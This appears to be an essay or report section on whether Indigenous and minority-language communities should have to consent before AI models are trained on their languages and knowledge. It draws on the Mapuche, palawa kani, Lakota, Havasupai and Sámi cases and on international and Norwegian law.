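2. Its language is one of those things. Earlier generations made it and passed it on, and for the Mapuche, who had lost land, forests and rivers, the signatories counted it among "the last resources that we possess".
3. Outsiders can damage a language or its speakers by what they do with it, for example by fixing a spelling that speakers reject or by publishing mistakes.
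4. Individual speakers cannot prevent this, because any one of them may lawfully help an outsider.
5. The people, acting through its own institutions, should therefore have authority over outside uses that could do such damage.

National minorities usually cannot rely on the first premise. Romansh speakers who feared that carelessly made software would harm their language would therefore have to ask the Swiss state to protect the language or consult them.

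The conclusion also falls short of what the Mapuche leaders asked for, which was free, prior and informed consent for any use of their heritage by others. Justifying that demand would require showing either that every outside use is potentially harmful or that a people may refuse even harmless uses. Most of the disagreement is about the harm, and it took a different form in each of three disputes.

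### Windows in Mapudungun

Microsoft presented the finished software on 30 October 2006. *El romance entre tecnología y lenguas originarias* (Zapata, 2006) reports that the company worked with Chile's education ministry, a university and CONADI, the state's agency for Indigenous development. Linguists, Mapuche speakers and native transcribers worked on about 150,000 terms. Although individual Mapuche people had taken part, the leaders objected that nobody had asked the Mapuche as a people. They accepted that Microsoft meant well. According to OhmyNews, Aucán Huilcamán, who announced the legal action, told an interviewer that he was not against the internet and that Mapudungun speakers should decide whether their language appeared on it.

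Their most concrete complaint was about spelling. Mapudungun was an oral language for most of its history and has several competing alphabets. In 2003 CONADI's council adopted one called Azümchefe, which the Windows project used. Desiderio Catriquir, a researcher at the Catholic University of Temuco, called the decision hasty and said the alphabet did not represent the sounds of the language. Notife's *El líder de los mapuches no quiere que Windows sea traducido* reports that Huilcamán preferred an older system, Ranguileo, which he considered closer to the original language and free of political interests.

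Microsoft's translation of its software into the Mapuche language supports the claim that outsiders can change a language. Speakers lose no words when Microsoft translates a menu, but if schools install the software, children learn the spelling it uses. Microsoft has then partly decided a spelling dispute that Mapuche people were still having. A language model would have more influence than a menu because it writes whole paragraphs.

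The case for stopping the software altogether is weaker. People who disliked it could keep using Windows in Spanish. José Calfuqueo, who headed CONADI's culture and education department, expected the project to help revive the language. At the launch, Microsoft said it wanted to help Mapuche people join the digital age, according to the news report *Mapuche Indians to Bill Gates*. OhmyNews reports that an appeals court in Temuco agreed on 23 November 2006 to hear the case, but there is no known ruling on whether the Mapuche had the right to decide. A duty to consult them before choosing an alphabet would have addressed the strongest complaint without depriving anyone of the software.

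### Wikipedia's article on palawa kani

Palawa kani, which its speakers write without capitals, is the only Aboriginal language in use in Tasmania today. Between six and twelve languages disappeared after British colonisation, and too little of any one survived to rebuild it. The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre, a community organisation, has led efforts to combine recovered words into a new common language, and has taught it since the early 1990s.

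In July 2012 the Centre asked the Wikimedia Foundation to remove the English Wikipedia article on palawa kani. Wikimedia took this as a claim to copyright in the whole language and refused. It said that copyright cannot stop people from using or discussing a language and that such a claim would chill free speech and harm research, according to Computerworld's *Monkey selfie, aboriginal language among Wikipedia copyright takedown requests*. Annie Reynolds, who coordinates the Centre's language programme, gave Global Voices different reasons for the request. She said that most of the information in the article was wrong and that some of it came from materials the Centre had distributed within the community, which nobody had asked permission to reproduce.

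Wikimedia was right about the language. Palawa kani is a harder case than most because identifiable people put it together in recent decades, and inventors of languages have claimed ownership before. Láadan Language's *Can a Language Be Owned?* recounts how James Cooke Brown claimed copyright in Loglan, a language he constructed. But the Centre describes palawa kani's words as retrieved from the original languages, so it has a better claim as their custodian than as their inventor. Wikimedia's stated reason did not address the complaint about copied materials, however, which copyright can cover.

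The errors matter more now than they did in 2012. Wikipedia is a standard source of training text, so a model that learns palawa kani from a faulty article can repeat its errors to users. The Centre keeps its dictionaries within the community, partly because it wants Aboriginal people to become competent in the language first. That aim is reasonable for a language with so few speakers, but restricting the dictionaries may leave model builders with little except the article that the Centre considers wrong.

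### Who holds the Lakota recordings

The Lakota dispute is over recordings and teaching materials, which copyright does cover, and it favoured the collector. Two non-Native people founded the Lakota Language Consortium, which publishes dictionaries, textbooks and apps. From 2005 its linguist, Jan Ullrich, worked with Delores Taken Alive, a fluent speaker from the Standing Rock Reservation, and with other elders there. After she died in 2020, her grandson Ray asked for recordings of her. According to Ray's account in *Standing Rock to sue to gain Lakota language materials* (Schafer, 2024), Ullrich said he could not share them without a grant. Ray then began posting daily lessons on Facebook, based on what his grandmother had taught him, and received a copyright notice.

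He took the notice to mean that he needed a company's permission to use his ancestral language. Legally he did not, because the consortium's rights cover its materials and not Lakota itself. But when one organisation has recorded many of the fluent elders and written the main teaching materials, its copyright gives it considerable practical control over how people learn the language.

The Standing Rock Sioux Tribe banned the Lakota Language Consortium from its lands in May 2022. In October 2024 the tribal council voted to sue for the recordings of tribal citizens and any works derived from them. The suit includes a claim of breach of contract. In May 2026 the consortium asked the tribal court to dismiss the suit (*Defendant's Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss*, 2026).

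In the consortium's defense, most of its board members are Native, and it promises on its website that the tribes will own all the language data, which it is working to move to community archives. But *Lakota elders helped a white man preserve their language* reports that at least three other tribes have raised concerns about how its co-founder, Wilhelm Meya, used recordings and historical records. Meya denies wrongdoing, and his spokesman produced letters of support from five tribes and tribal schools, so Lakota institutions are not united on the matter.

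One can side with Standing Rock about the recordings without believing that a people owns its language. A written agreement in 2005 on who would keep copies and who could publish them might have prevented much of the dispute. The tribe's demand for derived works could also matter for AI, because elders' recordings are good training data for a speech model. Whether a trained model counts as a derived work is legally unsettled.

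### Is a language shared without loss?

The main objection to all such claims is that using a language takes nothing away from anyone. If a thousand more people learn Lakota, its present speakers lose none of it and have more people to talk to. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, whom Speas quotes, argued that no people or political leadership could or should control a language, and that offering software in it steals nothing. Every speaker has also inherited the language, so a Mapuche programmer who wants to build a chatbot in Mapudungun has as good a claim to it as a community leader who wants to stop her.

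Property rights in language could also be abused. Mark Liberman, another linguist, asked whether elders who could license a language would refuse permission to people who wanted to criticise them. Someone can steal a language once it counts as property, as PARADISEC's *Power, open access and language rights* points out, and a company might also buy it.

Jane Simpson replied to Liberman in PARADISEC's *Sovereignty over languages and land* (2006). In the Australian Indigenous societies she knows, people have an unquestioned right to speak their parents' languages, so the elders' claim is only against outsiders. She compared languages with Aboriginal land in the Northern Territory, which trusts hold for the traditional owners and cannot legally sell. A similar law for languages could prevent a corporate purchase, though she expected it to cost a great deal and enrich lawyers. She thought it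 was usually better to teach outsiders what is polite, except where money is involved. Politeness is a weak safeguard against a model builder who downloads the text and never meets a speaker, though it may work with a linguist who has to live in the village.

New Zealand's Waitangi Tribunal investigates claims that the Crown has broken the Treaty of Waitangi, which it signed with Māori chiefs in 1840. Six claimants brought the claim known as Wai 262 in 1991, and the Tribunal published its main report on it, *Ko Aotearoa Tēnei*, in 2011. The report starts from kaitiakitanga, a guardianship that carries duties toward what is in one's care, and does not recommend that Māori own everything derived from their culture. Guardians need some control to carry out their duties, and how much depends on the thing and on what others want to do with it.

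The Tribunal proposed different levels of control over cultural works. Anyone could object to offensive or derogatory public use of a treasured work, something derived from it, or traditional knowledge. Guardians of the work or knowledge could insist on being consulted about its commercial use, and a new commission could require their consent where it found this appropriate. Works that merely drew on Māori themes would not need consent. The proposals did not bind the government, but in 2014 Parliament gave one tribe, Ngāti Toa, a right to be credited in certain uses of its haka "Ka Mate", though no power to forbid them.

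This answers much of the objection. People can share a language without using it up, which is a good reason to leave ordinary speech, study and criticism free. But something is lost when a secret is shared, and a guardian who has promised to protect a recording can fail to do so even if the original tape stays on the shelf. The Māori technologist Amber Craig similarly treats data as a living treasure for people to look after rather than own. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports her concern that companies will sell Māori knowledge back to Māori people.

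The approach fits particular works better than a whole language. A haka or a carving often has a known tribe or family as its guardian, but thousands of people share a language and no one group looks after all of it. The Tribunal treated the Māori language as a treasure, but mainly to argue that the Crown must help keep it alive. This suggests that builders of national models should consult the community before releasing a model that writes in its language, and get consent before training on recordings or knowledge that have identifiable guardians.

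The Tasmanian Aboriginal Centre's *Policy and Protocol for Use of palawa kani Aboriginal Language* (2019) shows how a community can apply different levels of control to its language. Anyone may use palawa kani place names. Tasmanian Aboriginal people need no permission to use the language for their own purposes, which addresses much of Liberman's worry. Other people must apply to the Centre, stating the purpose and audience, and the Centre can approve greetings, plant and animal names, and other simple phrases. An Aboriginal employee who wants words for a non-Aboriginal employer must tell the employer to apply. The Centre cannot legally enforce these rules for the language itself, so the policy relies on outsiders' willingness to ask.

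### Scarce texts and the "gold rush"

Scarcity is also a reason to treat texts in a small language differently from English web pages, even when they contain no secrets. Wiechetek and colleagues, who build language tools at a university in Tromsø, argue that such texts are valuable because so few people can write them well. They estimate that 20 billion words of text are available in Norwegian, ten thousand times the 2 million available in South Sámi. A single good author's work can make up a noticeable part of a small language's written record.

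Much of the better Sámi text is available to developers only because its writers trusted them. The university and Norway's Sámi Parliament have been building a Sámi collection since at least 2006, through agreements with publishers, newspapers, broadcasters and individual writers. One newspaper, *Ávvir*, gave every issue since 1996. Most writers were happy to share their work so long as developers used it only to make language tools and did not publish it in full. The collection therefore has an open part, mainly official documents, and a closed part for copyrighted work. Wiechetek and colleagues argue that later developers must keep to these agreements. If a developer used the closed texts for a general chatbot that can recite them, writers would have good reason to refuse the next request.

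Careless use can also damage the language itself. Most writers in the South Sámi collection learned the language at school, often with only a few hours of teaching a week, and their writing shows the influence of Norwegian or Swedish. Some write "I own red trousers" instead of the traditional "mine are red trousers". A model trained on this text will learn the borrowed construction as standard usage, and if people publish its output online, later models will learn from that too. A few bad machine-made sentences hardly matter in English because it has so much human writing, but they could soon make up a large share of the text available in South Sámi.

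Wiechetek and colleagues tested an English–South Sámi translation system on a news story about protests against wind farms on reindeer-herding land. The story described human rights violations by the Norwegian government, but the translation made the government appear to be helping. The test covered only one article and used a system from 2023, so newer systems may do better. Wiechetek and colleagues also make rival tools based on hand-written grammar rules, so they are not neutral. But their point about feedback does not depend on this example, because it applies to any system whose mistakes enter a small body of text faster than speakers can correct them.

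They are open to developers building tools for Sámi, and translation and text generation are high on the wish lists of the communities they work with. They want developers to credit their sources, have speakers check the output, and make the tools freely available to the community whose texts went into them. A national model could meet these conditions, but not if its developer scraped whatever Sámi text it could find and released the result unchecked.

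Scraping is common, though. Marie-Odile Junker, a linguist who works on online dictionaries of Algonquian languages in Canada, calls it a "gold rush" in *Data-mining and Extraction* (2024). She argues that AI developers are extracting resources that speakers and linguists built together. The dictionary project forbids unauthorised data mining, and Azin and colleagues report that it once demanded that AI repositories delete improperly extracted data. The First Peoples' Cultural Council (2026), which supports Indigenous languages in British Columbia, describes a "smash-and-grab" approach in which developers ignore the terms of use.

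Unlike a gold miner, a scraper leaves the dictionary where it was, but the community loses the chance to set conditions. Before a developer copies it, the community can ask for credit, corrections or a share of the benefits in return for access. Afterwards it can only ask the developer to delete the files, and other people may already have copies.

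## When a group has consented

A community can set conditions for a builder only if its agreement changes what the builder may do. Consent in this sense is an act of giving permission, so a favourable attitude isn't enough. A neighbour who takes a man's boat without asking has taken it without permission, even if the owner wouldn't have minded lending it. If the owner had said yes, the same trip would have wronged nobody. Likewise, a survey showing that most Sámi liked the idea of a Sámi chatbot would be useful to a ministry, but it would not authorise anyone to train one on Sámi recordings.

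### The conditions of consent

Consent is valid only if whoever gives it has authority over the matter, and a museum may own recordings without having that authority. Kerri J. Malloy, who teaches Native American and Indigenous studies in California, argues in Governing's *The Protection That Tribal Nations’ Data Needs* that access through an institution is not tribal consent, and that digitising old records does not authorise anyone to use them in AI. People often disagree about which body has the authority to consent.

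The people who agree must also know what they are agreeing to and be free to refuse. Their agreement must be specific enough to show which later acts it covers. They must be able to revoke it, at least for future uses, although this is difficult once a builder has trained a model.

Under the legal principle of "free, prior and informed consent", consent must come before the activity it covers. Malloy writes that when agencies approach a tribal nation after they have designed the system, chosen the contractor or acquired the data, "consultation becomes notice". Developers who build on an existing model such as Llama cannot get prior consent for the training it has already had.

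The condition that consent be free is easy to overlook because builders rarely threaten anyone. Suppose a ministry tells a small people that it can hand over its archive or do without a model in its language. This puts pressure on the people if the state already has a duty to support their language, because the ministry is offering that support only in exchange for their recordings. Norway has such a duty. *Samisk språk, kultur og samfunnsliv* (2026), a white paper from Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet, sets out the state's constitutional obligation to enable the Sámi to secure and develop their language. If a state had no such duty, this would be an ordinary offer that the people were free to refuse.

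### The Havasupai blood samples

The best-known case of consent that went wrong in this way involves the Havasupai, a people of some 650 members at the time, who live in a side canyon of the Grand Canyon and have a high rate of diabetes. In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the tribe, who understood that the research was about diabetes. The form they signed described a much broader study of the causes of "behavioral/medical disorders".

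In 2003 a Havasupai woman, Carletta Tilousi, went to a doctoral student's presentation at the university and learned that researchers had used the samples for other work. They had studied schizophrenia, inbreeding and the ancient migration of peoples into the Americas. The migration research contradicted the Havasupai account of their origins, which places them in the canyon from the beginning. The tribe banned the university's researchers from its land and sued. In April 2010 the university's governing board settled, paying $700,000 to 41 tribe members and returning the remaining blood.

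The case was settled, so no court decided whether the consent was valid. Therese Markow, the geneticist who led the work, defended it as ethical, and the wording of the form did cover more than diabetes. But the researchers described a narrower purpose to the donors than the one on the form, so the donors couldn't tell how much they were agreeing to. The form was also not specific enough, because "behavioral/medical disorders" covers most of medicine but doesn't obviously cover migration.

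The case also shows a harm that better individual consent forms could not have prevented. A finding about inbreeding reflects on every Havasupai, including those who never gave blood. Even if a donor had willingly signed a clear form for a study of ancient migration, the research on Havasupai blood would still have contradicted her cousins' origin story.

### Why individual permissions may not be enough

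Applied to language models, the argument for group consent runs as follows:

1. Training a model on a community's language and knowledge affects some interests that its members hold only together.
2. When an act needs permission because of an interest, the permission has to come from whoever holds that interest.
3. No member can waive alone an interest that she holds only together with others.
4. A builder with permissions from individual members may therefore still lack one that it needs.

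The first premise is true of some material but false of much else. The initiated members of a clan have a joint interest in a secret they all keep, because one disclosure ends it for everyone. Speakers of South Sámi have a joint interest in the standard of their written language, because careless machine-made text could change it for all of them. Including a Quechua cookery blog in a collection of 15 trillion tokens affects no identifiable shared interest. The blog's writer may have a copyright complaint, but it would be an individual one.

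States can also damage joint interests by recognising only individual ones. *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), by the UN's Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, relays an Indian organisation's report that a programme to digitise land records dispossessed Adivasi communities, as many of India's tribal peoples call themselves. The records did not provide for land that a community held in common. A licensing system that recognises only authors and website owners could overlook shared knowledge in the same way.

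A common objection is that most acts affect other people without giving them a veto. A novelist can write about her home village, and a linguist can publish a grammar. Parents who stop speaking Mapudungun to their children do more harm to the language than most software could, and nobody thinks they need the Mapuche people's permission. The argument therefore needs another premise, because the first premise is that training *affects* a joint interest, while the second applies only to acts that *need permission* because of one.

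Two things seem to give a community a stronger claim to a veto over the use of its material. The first is a duty already attached to the material, such as the limits that Sámi writers put on the use of their texts or the confidence in which clan members told an anthropologist a story. A builder who ignores such a duty breaks an existing arrangement. The second is the identity of the builder. A state governs the peoples inside it, often after suppressing their languages, while a novelist has no such power over her village. If a people has a right to self-determination, the state may not settle some matters for it, and the use of its sacred knowledge is probably one of them. If neither applies, the community can fairly ask the state to consult it but has a weak claim to a veto.

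In *The Morality of Freedom*, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives a reason why a group's claim can be stronger than any member's. One person's interest in a shared good may be too slight to impose a duty on others, while all the members' interests together are enough. A single Havasupai who disliked migration research could hardly have expected a university to drop it, but several hundred with the same stake in their history had a better case.

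The third premise needs a qualification, because individual members can waive some joint interests on a small scale and for purposes they can still control. A co-owner of a house can invite a guest to dinner but cannot sell the house alone. An elder can likewise tell a shared story to her grandchildren or record it for the village school without asking everyone. Giving the story to an AI developer that will publish the resulting model for anyone to copy is closer to a sale, because members can no longer control how it is used.

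Group consent does not replace individual consent. Approval from the Havasupai council could not have entitled a nurse to take blood from someone who refused. The Expert Mechanism's advice lists "individual and collective consent". A model builder who wants a living person's recordings of shared knowledge would need both.

Some groups have no body that can decide for all their members. Quechua speakers, for example, live in several countries and have no common assembly. If a builder needs their consent and nobody can give it, the requirement becomes a permanent ban, which would deny a translation tool to the many speakers who want one. One reply is that having nobody to ask does not remove the need for permission. Doctors may treat an unconscious patient as far as her interests require, but they may not enrol her in any study they like. A builder in a similar position could make tools that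 speakers plainly need, consult widely, and leave restricted material alone. This falls short of consent, and the builder should not call it that.

Many groups are better able to decide than builders assume. According to the Expert Mechanism, Colombia's 2018 census and a recent one in Brazil included processes for free, prior and informed consent, and the Inuit of Canada decided through their own governing bodies to hold a national health survey. The Mechanism does not say how many peoples took part in the census processes or whether any refused. In Colombia, agreement to the collection did not settle how the data would be used afterwards. The Mechanism reports that Indigenous peoples there came to mistrust the census because third parties and institutions used the data in inconsistent and uncertain ways.

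Deciding as a group can also make it easier to approve a project. If every speaker had to agree, one speaker could block a project that all the others wanted. A people that decides by vote or through its elders can overrule that speaker, except about her own recordings.

### Agreeing to uses that nobody can list

Most research has a purpose that the researcher can describe, but a general-purpose model is useful because its builder doesn't need to know what people will do with it. The same model can answer an airline's customers, write advertisements or screen job applicants. A request for texts "to develop AI in your language" is therefore about as vague as "behavioral/medical disorders".

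This makes two of the conditions hard to meet. The builder doesn't know what the later uses will be, so it cannot describe them and the agreement cannot specify them. But the builder can say which texts it wants, whether it will publish the weights, who can obtain the texts afterwards, and whether it will also use the texts to decide what counts as a good answer. Malloy proposes that an agency write a plan with the tribal nation before it trains or deploys a system that uses the nation's data. The plan would cover access, storage, how long the agency keeps the data, whether vendors may use it, and what happens if someone breaks the terms.

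Consent can still be valid despite the remaining uncertainty. People can validly agree to an open-ended arrangement if they understand that it is open-ended, as a poet does when she puts a poem in the public domain. The problem in Arizona was that donors thought they were agreeing to something narrow. A builder that intends to publish a model's weights should therefore tell the community that consenting means allowing almost any use by almost anyone. Many communities would refuse those terms, which is probably why builders prefer to describe the benefits.

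A group also has more reason to be cautious than a poet who gives away her own work, because today's speakers would be deciding for people not yet born.

Builders can reduce the problem by asking for consent to a narrower use. The Rapa Nui translator, for example, had a purpose that islanders could understand and judge. Biobanks, which store tissue for future research, often use "broad consent", in which donors agree to unspecified studies within limits and a committee reviews each one. A people could agree to a similar standing arrangement, with its own representatives deciding on each new model. This works while the builder keeps the model and the data on its own servers, but after an open release the representatives would have little left to decide.

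### What international law requires

Convention 169 of the International Labour Organization (ILO) is a treaty, unlike the United Nations (2007) Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples. It binds only the about two dozen states that have ratified it, which include Norway, Chile and Spain but not Switzerland, Singapore or India. In the Americas, the judgment in *Saramaka People v. Suriname* is the main authority on when a state must obtain a group's consent, not only consult it.

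| Provision | What it covers | What the state must do |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration, Article 11 | Cultural, intellectual, religious and spiritual property taken without consent | Provide redress, which may include returning the property |
| Declaration, Article 19 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect Indigenous peoples | Consult in good faith in order to obtain consent |
| Declaration, Article 31 | Cultural heritage, traditional knowledge, oral traditions and literature | Recognise and protect the people's right to control them |
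| Declaration, Article 32 | Projects affecting lands, territories and other resources | Consult in good faith in order to obtain consent |
| ILO Convention 169, Article 6 | Laws and administrative measures that may affect the peoples directly | Consult in good faith with the aim of agreement or consent |
| *Saramaka* (2007) | Large development or investment projects with a major impact in a people's territory | Consult, and also obtain consent according to the people's customs |

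Much of the disagreement is about the words "in order to obtain" in Articles 19 and 32. Many Indigenous organisations read them as a requirement, so that a state must stop if the group refuses. Many governments read them as describing the aim of the talks. The governments can point out that Article 10 explicitly forbids relocating a people without its consent, which shows that the drafters could write a prohibition when they intended one. But if a state may always go ahead after a refusal, it is hard to see what the word "consent" adds to "consult".

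James Anaya, then the UN's special rapporteur on Indigenous rights, took a middle position in 2009. He denied that Article 19 gives a general veto, but argued that the presumption that a state needs a people's agreement grows stronger as the effect on them becomes more serious and direct. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Saramaka* fits this reading. Suriname had granted logging and mining concessions in the forest where the Saramaka live. The court required consultation, a share of the benefits and a prior impact assessment for projects in the territory generally. It also required consent for large projects with a major impact.

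These rules fit national models awkwardly. The court in *Saramaka* derived its rule from the right to property in land, and training a model on a people's texts does not take resources from their land. Article 32 mentions "other resources", and the Expert Mechanism calls data a "cultural, strategic and economic resource", but the article then refers to minerals and water, so a court would have to read it unusually broadly to apply it to text. Article 19 and the ILO convention fit better. A ministry that commissions a model to represent the nation has arguably taken an administrative measure affecting the peoples the model includes, but a university team that downloads text from the web could reply that it has taken no such measure.

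Articles 11 and 31 are the most promising for a community that objects to training because they deal directly with culture and knowledge. Article 11 also calls for redress when such property is taken without consent. Scraping restricted ceremonial songs would be close to what the drafters had in mind, although the builder could argue that copying a song does not take it. Scraping ordinary conversation in an Indigenous language would be much further from what they had in mind.

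Private companies often do part of the work on national AI models. In June 2026, a UN working group presented guidance on consent in business activities to the Human Rights Council. The guidance grounds consent in self-determination and distinguishes it from prior consultation (Levi, 2026, *ONU publica diretrizes sobre consentimento livre, prévio e informado de povos indígenas*). A firm that trains a model for a ministry therefore cannot treat a record of meetings as proof of consent.

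### Where Norwegian law draws the line

Norway has gone further than most states in writing these duties into its own law. It was the first country to ratify the ILO convention, in 1990, and since July 2021 the Sámi Act has required authorities at every level of government to consult Sámi interests. The Sámi Parliament agreed to the bill. Under section 4-6, authorities must consult in good faith and with the aim of reaching agreement.

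Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet, the ministry responsible for Sámi policy, explains in its white paper that authorities must strive for agreement or consent but need not obtain it in every case that affects Sámi rights holders. If they have consulted properly, they can sometimes proceed without it.

In a 2017 case about a state order to reduce a reindeer herd, Norway's Supreme Court stated that authorities need free and informed prior consent for a measure that wholly removes a minority's basis of livelihood. The herder lost, so even a cut that he said would ruin his business did not count as such a measure.

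The UN Declaration does little to fill the gap between the two. In a 2018 judgment, the Supreme Court called it a central document of Indigenous law but found that its individual provisions did not appear to go further than binding conventions, above all ILO 169. The Sámi Parliament gives the Declaration more weight, arguing in a comment printed in the white paper that it reflects obligations states already have under the UN Charter, human rights treaties and customary law.

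A national language model almost certainly falls on the consultation side. A poor one could spread errors in South Sámi, misdescribe reindeer herding, or repeat a story that a family wanted to keep private. None of these would wholly remove anyone's livelihood. A state that replaced its Sámi translators and teachers with a bad model would be a harder case, but they would lose their jobs because of the staffing decision, not the model's training.

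The court's threshold was made for pasture, though, and it measures the wrong thing for language and knowledge. A herder can show how many animals he has lost, but a people whose restricted songs are in a public model may have lost no income, even though nobody can undo the release. It would be better to test whether the act is irreversible and how sensitive the material is. Within one model, these tests would require consultation for official documents in Northern Sámi and consent for recordings that people made in confidence. Norwegian courts have not adopted them.

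Consultation still has value if it comes early. A duty to consult differs in practice from a duty to obtain consent only when the Sámi refuse, and the law requires authorities to begin consulting while agreement is a real possibility. A ministry that consulted before collecting any text could learn which archives come with promises to their contributors and which mistakes speakers fear most, and it might get agreement without overruling anyone.

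### What UN bodies said about AI in 2025 and 2026

The UN's advisory bodies have not asked for the same thing. In May 2025 the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues' *Draft report* (2025) recommended that UN agencies working on AI ensure the "meaningful inclusion" of Indigenous peoples in their processes. The recommendation did not mention consent, and it addressed the agencies, not the states that build models. The Forum was much firmer about renewable energy. At its closing meeting in May 2026, it called on states to put consent into binding national frameworks for renewable energy and for mining the minerals it requires, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript.

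The Expert Mechanism, seven independent experts who advise the Human Rights Council, asked for more in the 2025 draft of its study on data, which is the closest thing to a UN standard for training AI models. It said states and companies should "ensure adherence to free, prior and informed consent" in AI. It also said those who hold Indigenous data should respect Indigenous governance of it, including on consent and reuse, when they put it into generative AI systems.

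The Mechanism defines Indigenous data broadly, as anything about, from or possibly affecting Indigenous peoples, and wants data collection concerning them to follow free, prior and informed consent "at all levels". Taken literally, this would require a builder to get a people's consent before training a model on a newspaper report about them. One objection is that most acts affect others without giving them a veto. The Mechanism partly concedes this by noting that rights and expectations cannot apply uniformly to all types of data or data holders, but it does not work out which types need consent. It also describes respect for consent in data governance as a legal obligation, while acknowledging that many states have yet to put consent into their own legislation.

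The study's advice is not binding. A draft resolution of the United Nations Human Rights Council took note of the study and only encouraged states "to consider implementing" the advice.

In July 2026 the Mechanism held a panel on AI in Geneva. The Asia Indigenous Peoples Caucus, in *EMRIP19* (2026), told it that others were already scraping and compiling Indigenous languages, oral histories and even faces without consent. States accepted the principle of consent in general terms. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, Australia's representative listed free, prior and informed consent among the principles that should guide AI governance. The European Union also called for respect for it. Neither committed to stopping a project if a people refused.

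Of the speakers, Maren Storslett of the Sámi Parliament in Norway addressed a national model most directly. She wanted the Sámi to be part of the government's AI initiative, so that new language models reflect their realities and benefit their communities. She also wanted free, prior and informed consent to apply throughout the life of AI systems. The two demands are compatible, but a government that hears mainly the first may collect Sámi text quickly and assume that a few meetings satisfy the second.

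None of the six invited speakers explained how a people would consent to a general-purpose model. The representative of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's agency for digital technologies, came closest, proposing to build the principle of consent into technical standards from the start. Noelani Arista, a Hawaiian historian at McGill University, observed that there was little agreement on what data sovereignty means, let alone on the mechanisms for it. She added that existing standards in the United States and Canada are guidelines without legal force. She asked the panel whether Indigenous peoples, or anyone else, have a right to refuse.

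## Language rights: a claim to be included and a claim to control

Many groups that want a say over a national model are not Indigenous peoples. Speakers of Romansh, Basque or Kven (a language of northern Norway closely related to Finnish) rely mainly on language rights, which lawyers developed for schools, courts and government offices long before language models existed.

Speakers of a minority or Indigenous language can make three claims on a state. They can ask it not to interfere with their use of the language, as a school does when it punishes children for speaking it in the playground. They can ask it to serve them in the language, as a tax office does when it answers letters in Kven. And they can ask to run the institutions that carry the language, such as schools and broadcasters.

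A state can meet one of these claims without meeting another. If a ministry released a chatbot fluent in Kven without consulting any Kven organisation, it would serve Kven speakers but give them no control. Service and control can also conflict. A state needs more text to offer more services, but speakers with control may tell it to stop collecting text.

### What three treaties give speakers

Article 27 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights mainly supports the claim not to be hindered. As Kommunal- og distriktsdepartementet explains, the state must also protect members of a minority from interference by private interests, and the article is usually read as requiring some positive measures. It does not specify which, so a Kven speaker could hardly use it to demand a chatbot in Kven. Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which both back national models, have not joined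 the covenant, and France has declared that Article 27 does not apply to it.

The European Charter for Regional or Minority Languages, which the Council of Europe adopted in 1992, mostly concerns services in minority languages. It protects languages but does not itself give speakers rights they can enforce in court. It covers only languages with a traditional presence in the country, so it does not cover Somali in Oslo. A state accepts the general duties in Part II toward all the languages covered. It also chooses detailed undertakings from Part III for the languages it selects, on schools, courts, public offices, media and other areas. Norway has accepted Part III for Northern, Lule and South Sámi, but not for Kven, Romani (spoken by its Romani people) or Romanes (spoken by its Roma).

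A committee of experts checks how each state is doing and recommends improvements but cannot enforce them. In the Council of Europe's *Ninth Evaluation Report on Norway* (2026), the experts found that nobody uses Lule or South Sámi in court and that people rarely use either with officials, although both have Part III protection. They also complained that Norway had mainly described its laws and offered little data on practice. Similarly, a model builder can list a language as supported without publishing any test results for it.

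The Framework Convention for the Protection of National Minorities, which the Council of Europe adopted in 1994, comes closest to supporting a claim to control. Members of a national minority may set up and manage their own private schools, though the state need not pay for them. The state must also create the conditions for them to participate effectively in public affairs, particularly those that affect them. It must only try to let them use their language with officials, in areas where they have long lived or are numerous, if they ask and there is a real need.

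The three treaties require the state not to interfere with speakers of a minority language, to take some action to support them, and to let them take part, but none gives a minority authority over what the state itself does with the minority's language. Courts and similar bodies have had to decide how much these duties require, and four of their cases are useful here. None involved software, so they apply to a state AI model only by analogy.

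### Forbidding a language that officials can speak

The Rehoboth Basters are a community of about 35,000 people in Namibia, descended from Khoi people and Afrikaans settlers. When Namibia became independent in 1990, it made English its only official language, although 0.8 per cent of the population spoke it as a mother tongue. In 1992 a regional commissioner told government employees to stop using Afrikaans in official letters and telephone calls.

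In *J.G.A. Diergaardt et al. v. Namibia* (2000), a majority of the UN Human Rights Committee found that Namibia had violated Article 26 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, on equality before the law, by instructing officials not to answer in Afrikaans even when they could. The majority accepted that the instruction deliberately targeted Afrikaans. It told Namibia to let officials reply in languages other than English without discriminating between them.

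Several members dissented, pointing out that Afrikaans now had the same status as Namibia's other unofficial languages and that the circular named it only because officials were still using it. This is a strong objection, and Namibia's failure to answer the allegations made the majority's finding easier to reach. The case is therefore weak authority for a general right to public services in one's own language. It better supports the narrower principle that a state needs a good reason to forbid its staff to use a language they already speak.

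Language models often learn some of a language that nobody planned to teach them. If a ministry ordered its chatbot to refuse questions in Afrikaans that it could answer well, the order would resemble the circular. It would be different if the model had never learned the language and the ministry didn't teach it. The ministry might have a good reason for a block, since a wrong answer about a medicine dose can be worse than a referral to a nurse, but it should then apply the same standard of accuracy to every language.

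The Basters also sought control, arguing that Namibia had violated their right to self-determination by ending their self-government. The UN Human Rights Committee declined to decide whether they were a "people", because its complaints procedure covers only individual rights. It also rejected their Article 27 claim to exclusive use of grazing land, finding that their link to the land had not given rise to a distinctive culture. A minority that wants authority over its language in a national model is therefore unlikely to win it through the complaints procedure. Even a successful complaint may change little. In 2004 the Committee expressed concern that Namibia had no mechanism for carrying out its decisions.

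### Serving some speakers and excluding others

In the 1960s Belgium divided most of its territory into single-language regions, and state schools taught in the language of their region. French-speaking parents in Dutch-speaking areas complained that their children could not get a state-supported education in French. The European Court of Human Rights rejected most of their complaints in *Certain aspects of the laws on the use of languages in education* (1968), usually called the Belgian Linguistic case. It held that the right to education does not oblige a state to fund schooling in the language that parents prefer.

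The parents won their challenge to one rule, which kept some children out of French-language schools in six communes on the edge of Brussels solely because of where their parents lived. The judges ruled by eight votes to seven that this was discrimination. A state may treat people differently if it has a legitimate aim and uses proportionate means, and this rule failed that test.

By analogy, a state does not have to build a model that works in every language spoken on its territory. But once it offers a service in a language, it needs a good reason to refuse that service to some of the speakers. The state would also be wise to have a reason, such as a lack of usable text, for including one minority language and leaving out another of similar size.

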